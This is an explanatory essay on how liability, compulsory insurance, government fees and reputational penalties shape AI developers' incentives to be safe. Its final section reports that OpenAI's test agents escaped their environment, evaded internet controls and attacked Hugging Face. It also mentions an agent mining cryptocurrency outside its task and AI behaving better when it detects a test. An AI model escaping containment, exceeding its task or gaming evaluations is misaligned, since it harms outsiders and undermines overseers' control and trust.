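A victim still has to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim, because the law doesn't introduce strict liability. The developer can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. In the formula, the law raises p somewhat for developers whom victims can already identify. It also covers people who modify open-weight models, but it doesn't help victims find those people or increase the assets they have to pay damages.

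U.S. senators introduced two bills on AI liability in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It would also require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. This would make a suit easier to start but wouldn't bring the developer's assets into the country. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish information about their models.

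Neither bill appears to have become law. In 2026, Ramakrishnan still expected ordinary tort law to govern most advanced AI development for the time being. Courts had by then begun to hear the first large group of tort suits over AI, including several against OpenAI.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a developer's fault had caused their injury. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

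The EU's revised Product Liability Directive passed in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, so the victim may have someone to sue even when the developer can't be reached.

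The directive also lets governments set up compensation funds for victims when everyone liable is insolvent or nobody can be held liable. Such a fund would help the victims but give the missing developer no reason to be careful. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and gives the result away could therefore escape strict liability under the directive even if a victim identified them, though the victim might still be able to sue for negligence under national law.

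## Can compulsory insurance do what liability cannot?

A developer with $2bn can't pay for a $10bn accident, but it may be able to pay an insurer $100m a year to cover one. The premium makes the developer pay now for a possible future loss, most of which would have fallen on other people. If the insurer charges careful developers less, the developer also has a reason to take care.

Suppose the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10bn accident, and a precaution costing $30m a year would cut the chance to 0.4%. Suppose also that victims are certain to win in court, and that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

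| | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution (excluding its $30m price) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $20m | $8m | $12m |
| Fully insured | $100m | $40m | $60m |

The uninsured developer won't spend $30m to save $12m, but the insured developer will spend it to save $60m.

The developer would still rather have no insurance, because full cover costs it $70m a year in total even with the precaution, compared with $20m without insurance. Most of the extra money would protect strangers, because the policy would pay them the $8bn that the developer could not. So a judgment-proof developer is unlikely to buy full cover unless somebody compels it to.

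### When insurance makes developers less careful

Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the precaution saves the developer nothing. Without insurance, the developer would have paid up to $12m for the precaution.

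A common remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. With a $1bn deductible, the precaution saves the developer $6m a year, half of what it saved without insurance. A $2bn deductible would restore the full $12m, but a larger one would add nothing, because the developer has nothing more to lose. To strengthen the incentive further, the insurer has to check whether the developer takes the precaution, then charge less if it does or refuse cover if it doesn't.

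The insurer doesn't have to be very good at this. Say that the premium falls by a fraction k of the reduction in expected loss. The precaution then saves the developer k × $60m, which is more than $12m if k is above 20%. More generally, in this simple model, full insurance makes a developer more careful if

k > A / D

where A is the developer's assets and D is the damage. The poorer the developer is compared with the harm it could do, the less accurate its insurer has to be. But if the developer could pay for all the damage itself, even perfect pricing would only match the incentive it had already.

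### What else an insurer could correct

Trout reaches a similar conclusion in a more general way. He asks what makes companies too careless without insurance, and then whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. He writes that everyone agrees they sometimes do, but that people disagree about how often, how strongly and under what conditions.

Trout thinks insurers can correct several problems besides a shortage of assets. One is the expectation of a government bailout, which limits a company's losses much as bankruptcy does. He also lists financial distress, managers' focus on short-term profits, and overconfidence. Insurance could help with overconfidence because the insurer risks its own money on its own estimate. A founder who puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01% still has to pay a premium based on 1% if that is the insurer's estimate.

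A developer that pays for safety research can't easily stop its rivals from benefiting. A hypothetical $50m research project might reduce expected losses by $20m at each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all four would save $80m in claims. Trout lists research among the ways insurers reduce losses, along with monitoring customers, enforcing private safety codes and lobbying governments for stricter rules.

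He sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that hurt people other than a product's buyers, where market forces do least.

### A narrow mandate

Trout therefore wants governments to make a few major AI developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, the developers would all be covered by a single specialised insurer, a mutual that they owned. The law would also make the developer strictly liable, or the only party liable, so that victims and the insurer would know who had to pay.

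A single insurer can't lose customers to a rival that charges less and scrutinizes them less. If developers owned the insurer jointly, each would also have a financial reason to watch the others, as American nuclear operators do through their institute. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure. A premium paid to a captive stays within the same business, so it puts little outside pressure on the developer.

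Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain a great deal from such a law. However, he argues against a broad mandate that would let developers meet the requirement with shallow cover.

A mutual with so few members would struggle to build up enough money. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $100bn accident. Each would pay $1bn a year, so the mutual would need 25 years to collect enough for one claim. But the chance of at least one accident in the first ten years is about 33%, and the mutual would have collected at most $40bn by then. It could borrow, or charge its surviving members afterwards, but then victims would again depend on whether those developers could pay.

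### Could the leading developers pay $20bn themselves?

AI companies' finances have changed a great deal since 2025, when Trout considered whether the leading developers would be judgment-proof. A $20bn accident would bankrupt most companies, but Anthropic could now pay for one out of its savings.

Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* reports that Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, so $20bn would have taken about 15% of it. In November the company sold 956 million shares to the public at $83 each. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it had also planned to sell $26bn of shares privately. Together these sales would add about $105bn before fees and bring the total to roughly $237bn, not counting what the company has earned or spent since June.

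Alphabet, Google's parent company, had even more cash than Anthropic in June, so it could pay too. Whether OpenAI could pay is harder to tell, as it hasn't yet sold shares to the public. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50bn. A $20bn accident would cost nearly five months of that revenue, but most of the revenue may already be committed to running the business.

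Anthropic also has contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could total up to $807bn, according to a tally in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Suppose an accident drove away Anthropic's customers and left it owing victims $20bn, and the company went bankrupt with $237bn. If its suppliers claimed the whole $807bn on equal terms with the victims, everyone would get about 29% of what they were owed, and the victims would share $5.7bn. That is close to a worst case, because Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts and suppliers could rent much of the computing power to someone else. Still, Mowshowitz notes that the company's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, so there is some doubt that it can pay its debts, despite its cash.

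Anthropic's stock market value, about $1.3tn after its first day of trading, is a poor guide to how much victims could collect. The shares would probably fall sharply after a catastrophe, just when the company needed to sell new ones to pay claims.

Compulsory insurance against a $20bn disaster would do little to correct a shortage of assets at Anthropic or Alphabet, though it might still correct overconfidence. The case for it is stronger for a $1,000bn disaster. With A at $237bn, insurance would make Anthropic more careful if the premium reflected more than about 24% of any reduction in risk. For a developer with $2bn, the threshold would be only 0.2%, but the developer might be unable to afford the premium. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% a year, the premium would be $1bn, or half of everything the developer owned. A mandate would then push the developer out of the business, which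 could be the right result if its work wasn't worth the risk to everyone else.

### What insurers sell now

Nobody sells anything close to that much cover. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50m per policy, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Covering a $20bn accident would take 400 such policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that billions of dollars of cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", though the biggest AI companies were willing to buy it.

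These companies' willingness to buy insurance fits the theory, because they have a lot of their own money to protect. Even a small policy can reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk. Insurers often run simulated tests of a model before agreeing to cover it, so the policy comes with a sort of audit.

In a registration statement filed on 26 October 2026 and quoted in the National Law Review, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, might have enough "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses.

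Like the other warnings in the filing, these are partly there for legal protection, but they match what insurers are telling reporters. If the law required $20bn of cover now, it would in effect ban advanced AI development until someone created an insurer that could provide it. A $50m requirement would be easy to meet, but too small to matter to the largest companies.

Cover is also becoming less certain for businesses that use AI. Most American companies rely on commercial general liability insurance when outsiders sue them over injuries or property damage. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so they might cover harm it caused, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is covered silently.

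In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The National Law Review warns that insurers may be able to invoke this phrase even when AI was only one of several causes. The insurer Berkley has added an "Absolute" exclusion to some of its specialist policies, and this exclusion might apply whenever AI played any part in the events.

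Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. But filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, as AIG and Chubb have with Verisk's wording, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, represents the businesses that buy insurance, and it has told insurers on their behalf that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would lead to more disputes.

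These exclusions have some benefit for safety, because a solvent business that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to choose a reliable system. If the business is nearly bankrupt, though, the exclusion mostly moves the loss to the victim.

Policies written specifically for AI have gaps too. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Both kinds of policy might exclude an agent such as ROME, which mined cryptocurrency although that wasn't its task.

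### The warning from cyber insurance

The National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, from silent cover to exclusions and then to specialised policies. That precedent gives little reason to hope that insurers will make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in a 2025 paper whose title refers to the "limits" of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

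Critics of regulation by insurance have collected examples of insurers failing as regulators in other industries. As Trout summarises them, some insurers charged too little to win business, and others failed to coordinate. Some encouraged their customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

Catastrophic AI risk looks harder to price than computer attacks because insurers would have few claims to learn from. Four developers with a 1% yearly risk each would produce one claim every 25 years on average, and the technology would have changed completely by then. But an insurer with four customers could inspect each of them far more closely than one with thousands, and the monopoly insurer in Trout's design would have no competitor to undercut it. The design therefore addresses some of the critics' complaints.

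Compulsory insurance doesn't deal with hidden information. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026. If someone had reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. That would make executives take reported problems more seriously, but also give them a reason to discourage reports.

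### The state as last insurer

Some industry officials want the American government to cover AI losses that are too large for private insurers. A free guarantee would make moral hazard worse, because developers would keep their profits while taxpayers paid for the disasters. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government instead require developers to pay for the coverage.

Trout argues that the government is already an unpaid insurer to some extent, since it can't credibly promise to let an important industry collapse or leave victims without help. The United States has charged nuclear plants for this sort of protection before, but crudely. The fee was a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce it by designing a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely.

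Under Trout's proposal, developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each one was. If the experts put the chance of a $1,000bn disaster at 0.1%, for example, the fee might be $1bn.

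The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say that a disaster is likelier than 1 in 100, but the experts predicted on average that only 15% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each expert should expect an honest answer to score best, provided that most of the others are honest.

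Developers would want to understate the danger to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber the developers. A developer might then exaggerate the danger from its rivals to raise their costs, but the large majority of independent experts would limit the effect of this too. Trout also suggests fining developers that collude and rewarding whistleblowers.

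The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is found by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1m, the project would receive $16m, with the government providing $12m. If one developer gave the full $4m, the government would add nothing.

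Trout acknowledges that the survey and funding methods both need more testing. Even honest experts may disagree enormously about rare disasters. If they put the chance at 0.01%, the $1bn fee would become $100m, and at 1% it would be $10bn. The government also could not compensate anyone after a disaster that destroyed society. The fee could still do some good, because it is a tax on risk that the developer pays in advance.

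### Developers who don't insure

Drivers can easily ignore a law that requires car insurance, so governments often ask for proof of insurance before registering a car. Similarly, an insurance mandate for AI would affect unknown developers only if they had to show proof of insurance to get something they needed. For instance, a cloud provider might refuse to rent large numbers of processors to an uninsured customer.

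A developer could stay anonymous to the public, but its insurer would need to know who it was and what it was building to check its precautions and set a sensible price. A malicious developer would presumably lie on the application. Insurers also don't normally pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose, so the developer's victims might get nothing even if it had a policy.

Insurance also doesn't fully correct for hiding, because an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, not for all the harm its customer might do. In the first example, if victims have a 1% chance of tracing an accident to the developer, the fair premium falls from $100m a year to $1m. Trout's government fee avoids this problem because it depends on the risk of a disaster, not on whether anyone can prove who caused it.

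But the fee applies only above a threshold of computing power. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model may spend only a few hundred dollars and stay far below that threshold. Suppliers could withhold very little that such a person needs except the model itself, and copies of it are already circulating.

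## When do customers and investors punish an unsafe firm?

Customers and investors can punish a company without a court or an insurer. If a bank cheats its customers, they can move their money elsewhere, and investors who expect them to leave will pay less for the bank's shares. Economists call this a reputational loss. Studies of other industries suggest that fear of this loss protects people who deal with a company but does little for third parties.

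### Measuring a lost reputation

Researchers usually measure reputational losses with an event study, which looks at how a company's share price moves when bad news becomes public. Shares also move for unrelated reasons, so the researchers first estimate how the price would have changed without the news:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its usual daily change when the market doesn't move. The gap between the actual return and the expected one is the abnormal return. The researchers convert it into money and subtract what the company has to pay:

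reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − fines − compensation

In an invented example, a company worth $10bn has an α of 0 and a β of 1. When a regulator announces that the company misled customers, its shares fall 2% while the market rises 1%. The abnormal fall is 3%, or $300m. If the company has to pay a $40m fine and $60m in compensation, the remaining $200m is its reputational loss. This is roughly what investors expect it to lose because customers leave, suppliers want better terms or lenders charge more.

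Some of the $200m could have other causes. The company may have to give up a profitable practice, for instance, or investors may be expecting further fines that never come.

Reputational losses can be very large when the victims are the company's own investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies lost 38% of their market value on average when news of their false accounts came out. Of that loss, 8.8% came from expected legal penalties, 24.5% from investors correcting their view of what the company had been worth, and 66.6% from lost reputation.

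### Polluters mostly lose what the law takes

A company that poisons a river usually harms people who have never bought anything from it. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell significantly, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters more than reputation does.

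*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The researchers had details of fines for 148 of them. The firms' shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when it first reported formal charges.

Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a polluter's market value, but the average fall in share value was only 0.62%, so subtracting the penalties leaves no reputational loss. That comparison includes cases that the press first reported when the company settled, when investors may already have known about them. Without those cases, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the fall, but that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shares lost more value when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, but the type of harm made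 no clear difference.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result, then repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. The original cases all came from one newspaper and ended before social media and before environmental investing became common, so polluters might have been expected to suffer more in the newer data. Share prices instead fell by less than before. Legal penalties had grown, but more slowly than the companies' market values.

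Brady's *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2018), a student thesis on American companies from 1980 to 2016, suggests that share prices fell less because investors had begun to follow companies' environmental records, so new violations surprised them less. But penalties also fell relative to company value, which could explain the same result. Brady also thinks that polluters may suffer long-term reputational damage, which a study of the few days around an announcement could miss.

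### The same regulators, different victims

Pollution differs from fraud in many ways besides who gets hurt. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) make a closer comparison in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* by looking only at financial misconduct in Britain between 2001 and 2011.

British regulators in those years normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Investors also almost never sued firms in Britain. Investors therefore learned almost everything at once and didn't have to guess the size of the penalty.

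Armour and his co-authors began with 341 enforcement cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They were left with 40 after dropping the cases where news had leaked, where the regulator hadn't specified the compensation, or where a change of ownership or other news could have affected the share price.

In 26 of these cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products or delaying important announcements. Abbey Life, part of Lloyds, paid a £1m fine and £140m in compensation in 2002 for mis-selling policies that were meant to pay off mortgages. In the other 14 cases, the victims were third parties. For instance, Abbey National was fined £2.32m in 2003 for breaking money-laundering rules, which exist to protect the public from crime.

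| Who was wronged | Cases | Change in share value | Fines and compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None |

(The percentages are averages, as a share of the company's market value. The small rise in the third-party cases could easily be chance.)

Fines alone averaged 0.19% of the company's value when third parties were the victims and 0.13% when customers or investors were, so smaller fines don't explain why investors ignored the third-party cases.

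The paper is best known for finding that reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was 1.41% and the average fine was 0.15%. Fines and compensation together averaged 0.27%, so the reputational loss was about five times what the companies paid.

Armour and colleagues also checked whether investors were only reacting to the loss of a profitable practice. Share prices did not fall more for companies that had clearly profited from their misconduct, such as by mis-selling products, than for companies that had been careless with customers' confidential information or slow to carry out their orders. Adding back the excluded cases made the falls smaller but didn't change the general pattern.

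The third-party group is the weakest part of the evidence. It has only 14 cases, and half are failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would have noticed. The group provides little evidence of how investors would treat a company that killed third parties.

The pollution studies partly fill this gap because they cover more visible harm. In one 1986 case, a Kerr-McGee storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma.

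### Why customers don't punish for strangers

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier study of 283 violations, explains the pattern with the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they can't stop buying from the company because they were never its customers. Its customers could leave, but the metal plating they buy is as good as before. A customer who left would have to find another supplier, and any benefit would go to the fishermen.

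Some economists disagree, and the effects they point to presumably happen sometimes, but on average these don't seem to cost polluters very much. Karpoff and colleagues describe the arguments. Customers may boycott a polluter on principle, and employees may want higher pay to work for one. A town may refuse to let a careless waste company build an incinerator nearby. Evidence that a company falsified its environmental records may also make customers doubt the quality of its products.

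### What buyers of AI will pay for

Buyers will pay for an AI that obeys them, but they have much less reason to pay for one that avoids harming other people. If an agent overloads a stranger's website while completing a task, its user may never find out.

The British figures can illustrate how much this matters, although nobody knows whether they apply to AI. Suppose a developer worth $100bn faces a 10% chance each year of an accident that costs its users $500m, and a 10% chance of one that costs outsiders the same amount. Courts would make it pay the victims in full in both cases, but only the accident that harms users would damage its reputation, and that damage would lower its value by 2.31%.

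| | Accident to users | Accident to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $500m | $500m |
| Reputational loss | $2,310m | $0 |
| Total cost to the developer | $2,810m | $500m |
| Yearly value of halving the 10% risk | About $140m | $25m |

The developer would spend more than five times as much to protect its users as to protect outsiders. If the outsiders couldn't work out whose AI had harmed them, the developer would have no financial reason to protect them.

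Some buyers even want a product that can harm others. WormGPT's customers paid for help with crimes such as phishing, so a version that couldn't be used to harm people would have been less useful to them.

Harm to outsiders can still frighten customers if it shows that the developer has lost control. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers without orders might also break into parts of its owner's network that are off limits. A polluting factory worries its customers less, because its products may still be good. But when a fraudster uses an obedient AI to rob somebody, the AI's other customers learn nothing bad about how it will serve them. Reputation therefore gives developers more reason to make their systems controllable than to make them harmless.

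### Hidden quality and certificates

Customers can reward a firm for safety only if they can tell how safe its products are. In his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products off the market. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which makes the average car on sale even worse.

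Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose half of the systems on sale are built carefully and half carelessly. A carefully built system costs $80 a month to provide and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a carelessly built one costs $30 and is worth $40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average value. At that price careful developers lose $10 a month per customer, so they leave the market or become careless too. Buyers then expect every system to be carelessly built and pay no more than $40, even though buyers and careful developers would both gain from the sale of a carefully built system at $90.

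A certificate from an independent tester can solve this problem. If testing adds $5 a month, a careful developer spends $85 a month to provide a certified system and can charge up to $100.

Certification can work even if the tester makes some mistakes. Suppose every developer applies for a certificate, and all of the careful systems pass but so do 20% of the careless ones. The average certified system is then worth $90 to a buyer, which still covers the careful developer's costs. But if half of the careless systems pass, the average falls to $80 and careful developers leave the market again. In this example, certification fails once more than a third of the careless systems pass.

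That standard could be hard to meet for rare failures, because it can take millions of tests to show that a system almost never fails badly, and an AI may behave better when it detects a test. The tester may also be reluctant to fail a developer that pays it. And a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version, or about a copy that somebody else has altered.

Even a perfect certificate only lets buyers know what they are getting. Suppose a precaution costs $10 a month and prevents $50 of harm to outsiders. A selfish buyer who knew which systems included it would choose one without it to save the $10. Someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer that would have to pay the victims, therefore has to require a certificate of harmlessness.

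### Share prices after AI failures and cyberattacks

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced the companies' value. It also found that small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and that the effect had grown stronger in recent years.

Inaccurate AI reduced company value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. This roughly fits the idea that customers protect themselves. An inaccurate product is worth less to almost every buyer, whereas an unfair one may harm outsiders, such as people whose job applications it rejects. But the ranking doesn't directly test this idea, because it doesn't separate safety failures that injured users from those that injured bystanders.

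Research on cyberattacks is a reason to be cautious about event studies like this one. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) covers cyber incidents at 119 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, a highly statistically significant drop.

The usual tests can be misleading, though, because they may not allow for share prices becoming more volatile around an incident, or for the prices of similar companies moving together. If two hospital companies' shares fall for the same reason, the falls aren't independent evidence. After Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, their best estimate was still an average fall of 0.89%, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

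Some kinds of incident did clearly lower companies' value, by 1.3% on average for data breaches and 5.21% for incidents at health companies. The researchers couldn't show that ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, had a significant effect. A data breach often exposes customers' information, while ransomware may mainly disrupt the company itself. The difference in effect also fits the idea that customers mostly react to harm to themselves, though the study didn't set out to compare victims.

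Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks, whereas event studies only show how investors react after something has gone wrong. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and used software to group them by topic. This gave usable measures of news about four types of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each type of news.

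Only news about misinformation was reliably linked to stock returns. After Shen adjusted for other common influences on returns, the shares most sensitive to this news beat the least sensitive by about half a percentage point a month. Even this link probably has little to do with misinformation, because coverage of misinformation peaked mainly when governments made AI policy, such as when the EU passed its AI Act. Shen therefore thinks investors were responding to how clear the rules were.

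The topics didn't produce a usable measure of news about AI system failures, the category closest to losing control, so we can't tell from the study whether investors price them. Shen expected that they probably wouldn't yet. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies has little to fear from an accident that affects only one of them, but should worry about a failure that could damage the whole economy. Shen thinks such a failure is possible if AI becomes deeply integrated into production and infrastructure.

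### What companies tell their investors

Investors can't react to risks they don't know about. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but a serious danger to strangers may not qualify if it wouldn't cost the company much.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much AI harm these disclosures cover. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports before and after. For each of these, they checked whether the company had mentioned the relevant type of risk, from a list of 24.

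For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and didn't mention it in its next report. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk in the chatbot incident, but not the type that harmed the news sites.

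The disclosures also tended to mention harm only to the company. This was true for 245 of the 383 incidents involving the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems for which Alphabet and other companies had disclosed the relevant risk.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure hardly improved for harms to society, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all incidents.

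The study has important limits. AI models did most of the classification, although they usually agreed with a human who checked samples of their work. A company can also count as mentioning a type of risk with only a vague sentence about AI errors. And a company's silence about a harm doesn't prove that the harm cost it nothing, since even an expensive accident at a company as large as Amazon may be too small for investors to care about.

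Better disclosure can make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. But miners work for the company, so they are counterparties. Investors might respond much less to a record of harm to strangers.

Large fines could give investors a reason to care about strangers too. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. The pollution studies suggest that investors would take such fines seriously, since share prices fell further when the eventual penalty was larger. But fines would have the same problems as liability, because regulators would have to find the developer and the developer would need enough money to pay.

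This evidence on share prices and disclosures comes from companies that are listed or that file reports with American regulators. It leaves out pseudonymous developers and OpenAI, which was linked to more of the recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. OpenAI has no public share price, so the best sign of whether customers have punished it is how much they kept spending after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

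## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face cost OpenAI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI is well known and has paying customers and investors with a lot to lose. It had more than $130bn on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Lawsuits, customers and investors should be able to make OpenAI careful if they can make any developer careful.

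### Who found out, and when

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. More information became public over the next four months.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
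| 16 July | Hugging Face | Somebody had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI | How the agents had worked together |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two research groups | Detailed accounts of 37 and 91 pages |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

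The two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, may not have been able to judge how OpenAI handled those signs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, and some of the signs came weeks before the attack.

The figure of more than 80 comes from what OpenAI told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, whose office had opened an investigation in September. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that it is higher than both the number OpenAI has made public and the number outside researchers have found. On 16 September, CNA reports, OpenAI published new disclosure rules that promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", but two months later the public learned the total from the state rather than from OpenAI.

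Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that they are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A developer can lose control of an agent during a test without the agent harming anyone outside the company.

### What OpenAI admits and what California alleges

On 16 November, California became the first state to sue over the attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and had compromised parts of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to KPBS, OpenAI has also admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

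The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its testing. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

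Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found. In Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman calls the incident a complete mistake but rejects the state's description of it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. As Weil explained, courts in negligence cases seldom ask whether an activity was worth doing at all. If a court accepted the state's argument, it could restrict a kind of testing without identifying a specific precaution that OpenAI neglected.

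OpenAI will probably also struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody told the agents to attack, because California law no longer lets a developer escape liability by saying the AI acted autonomously.

### Other suits and claims for compensation

On 29 September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI considers the suit to be without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

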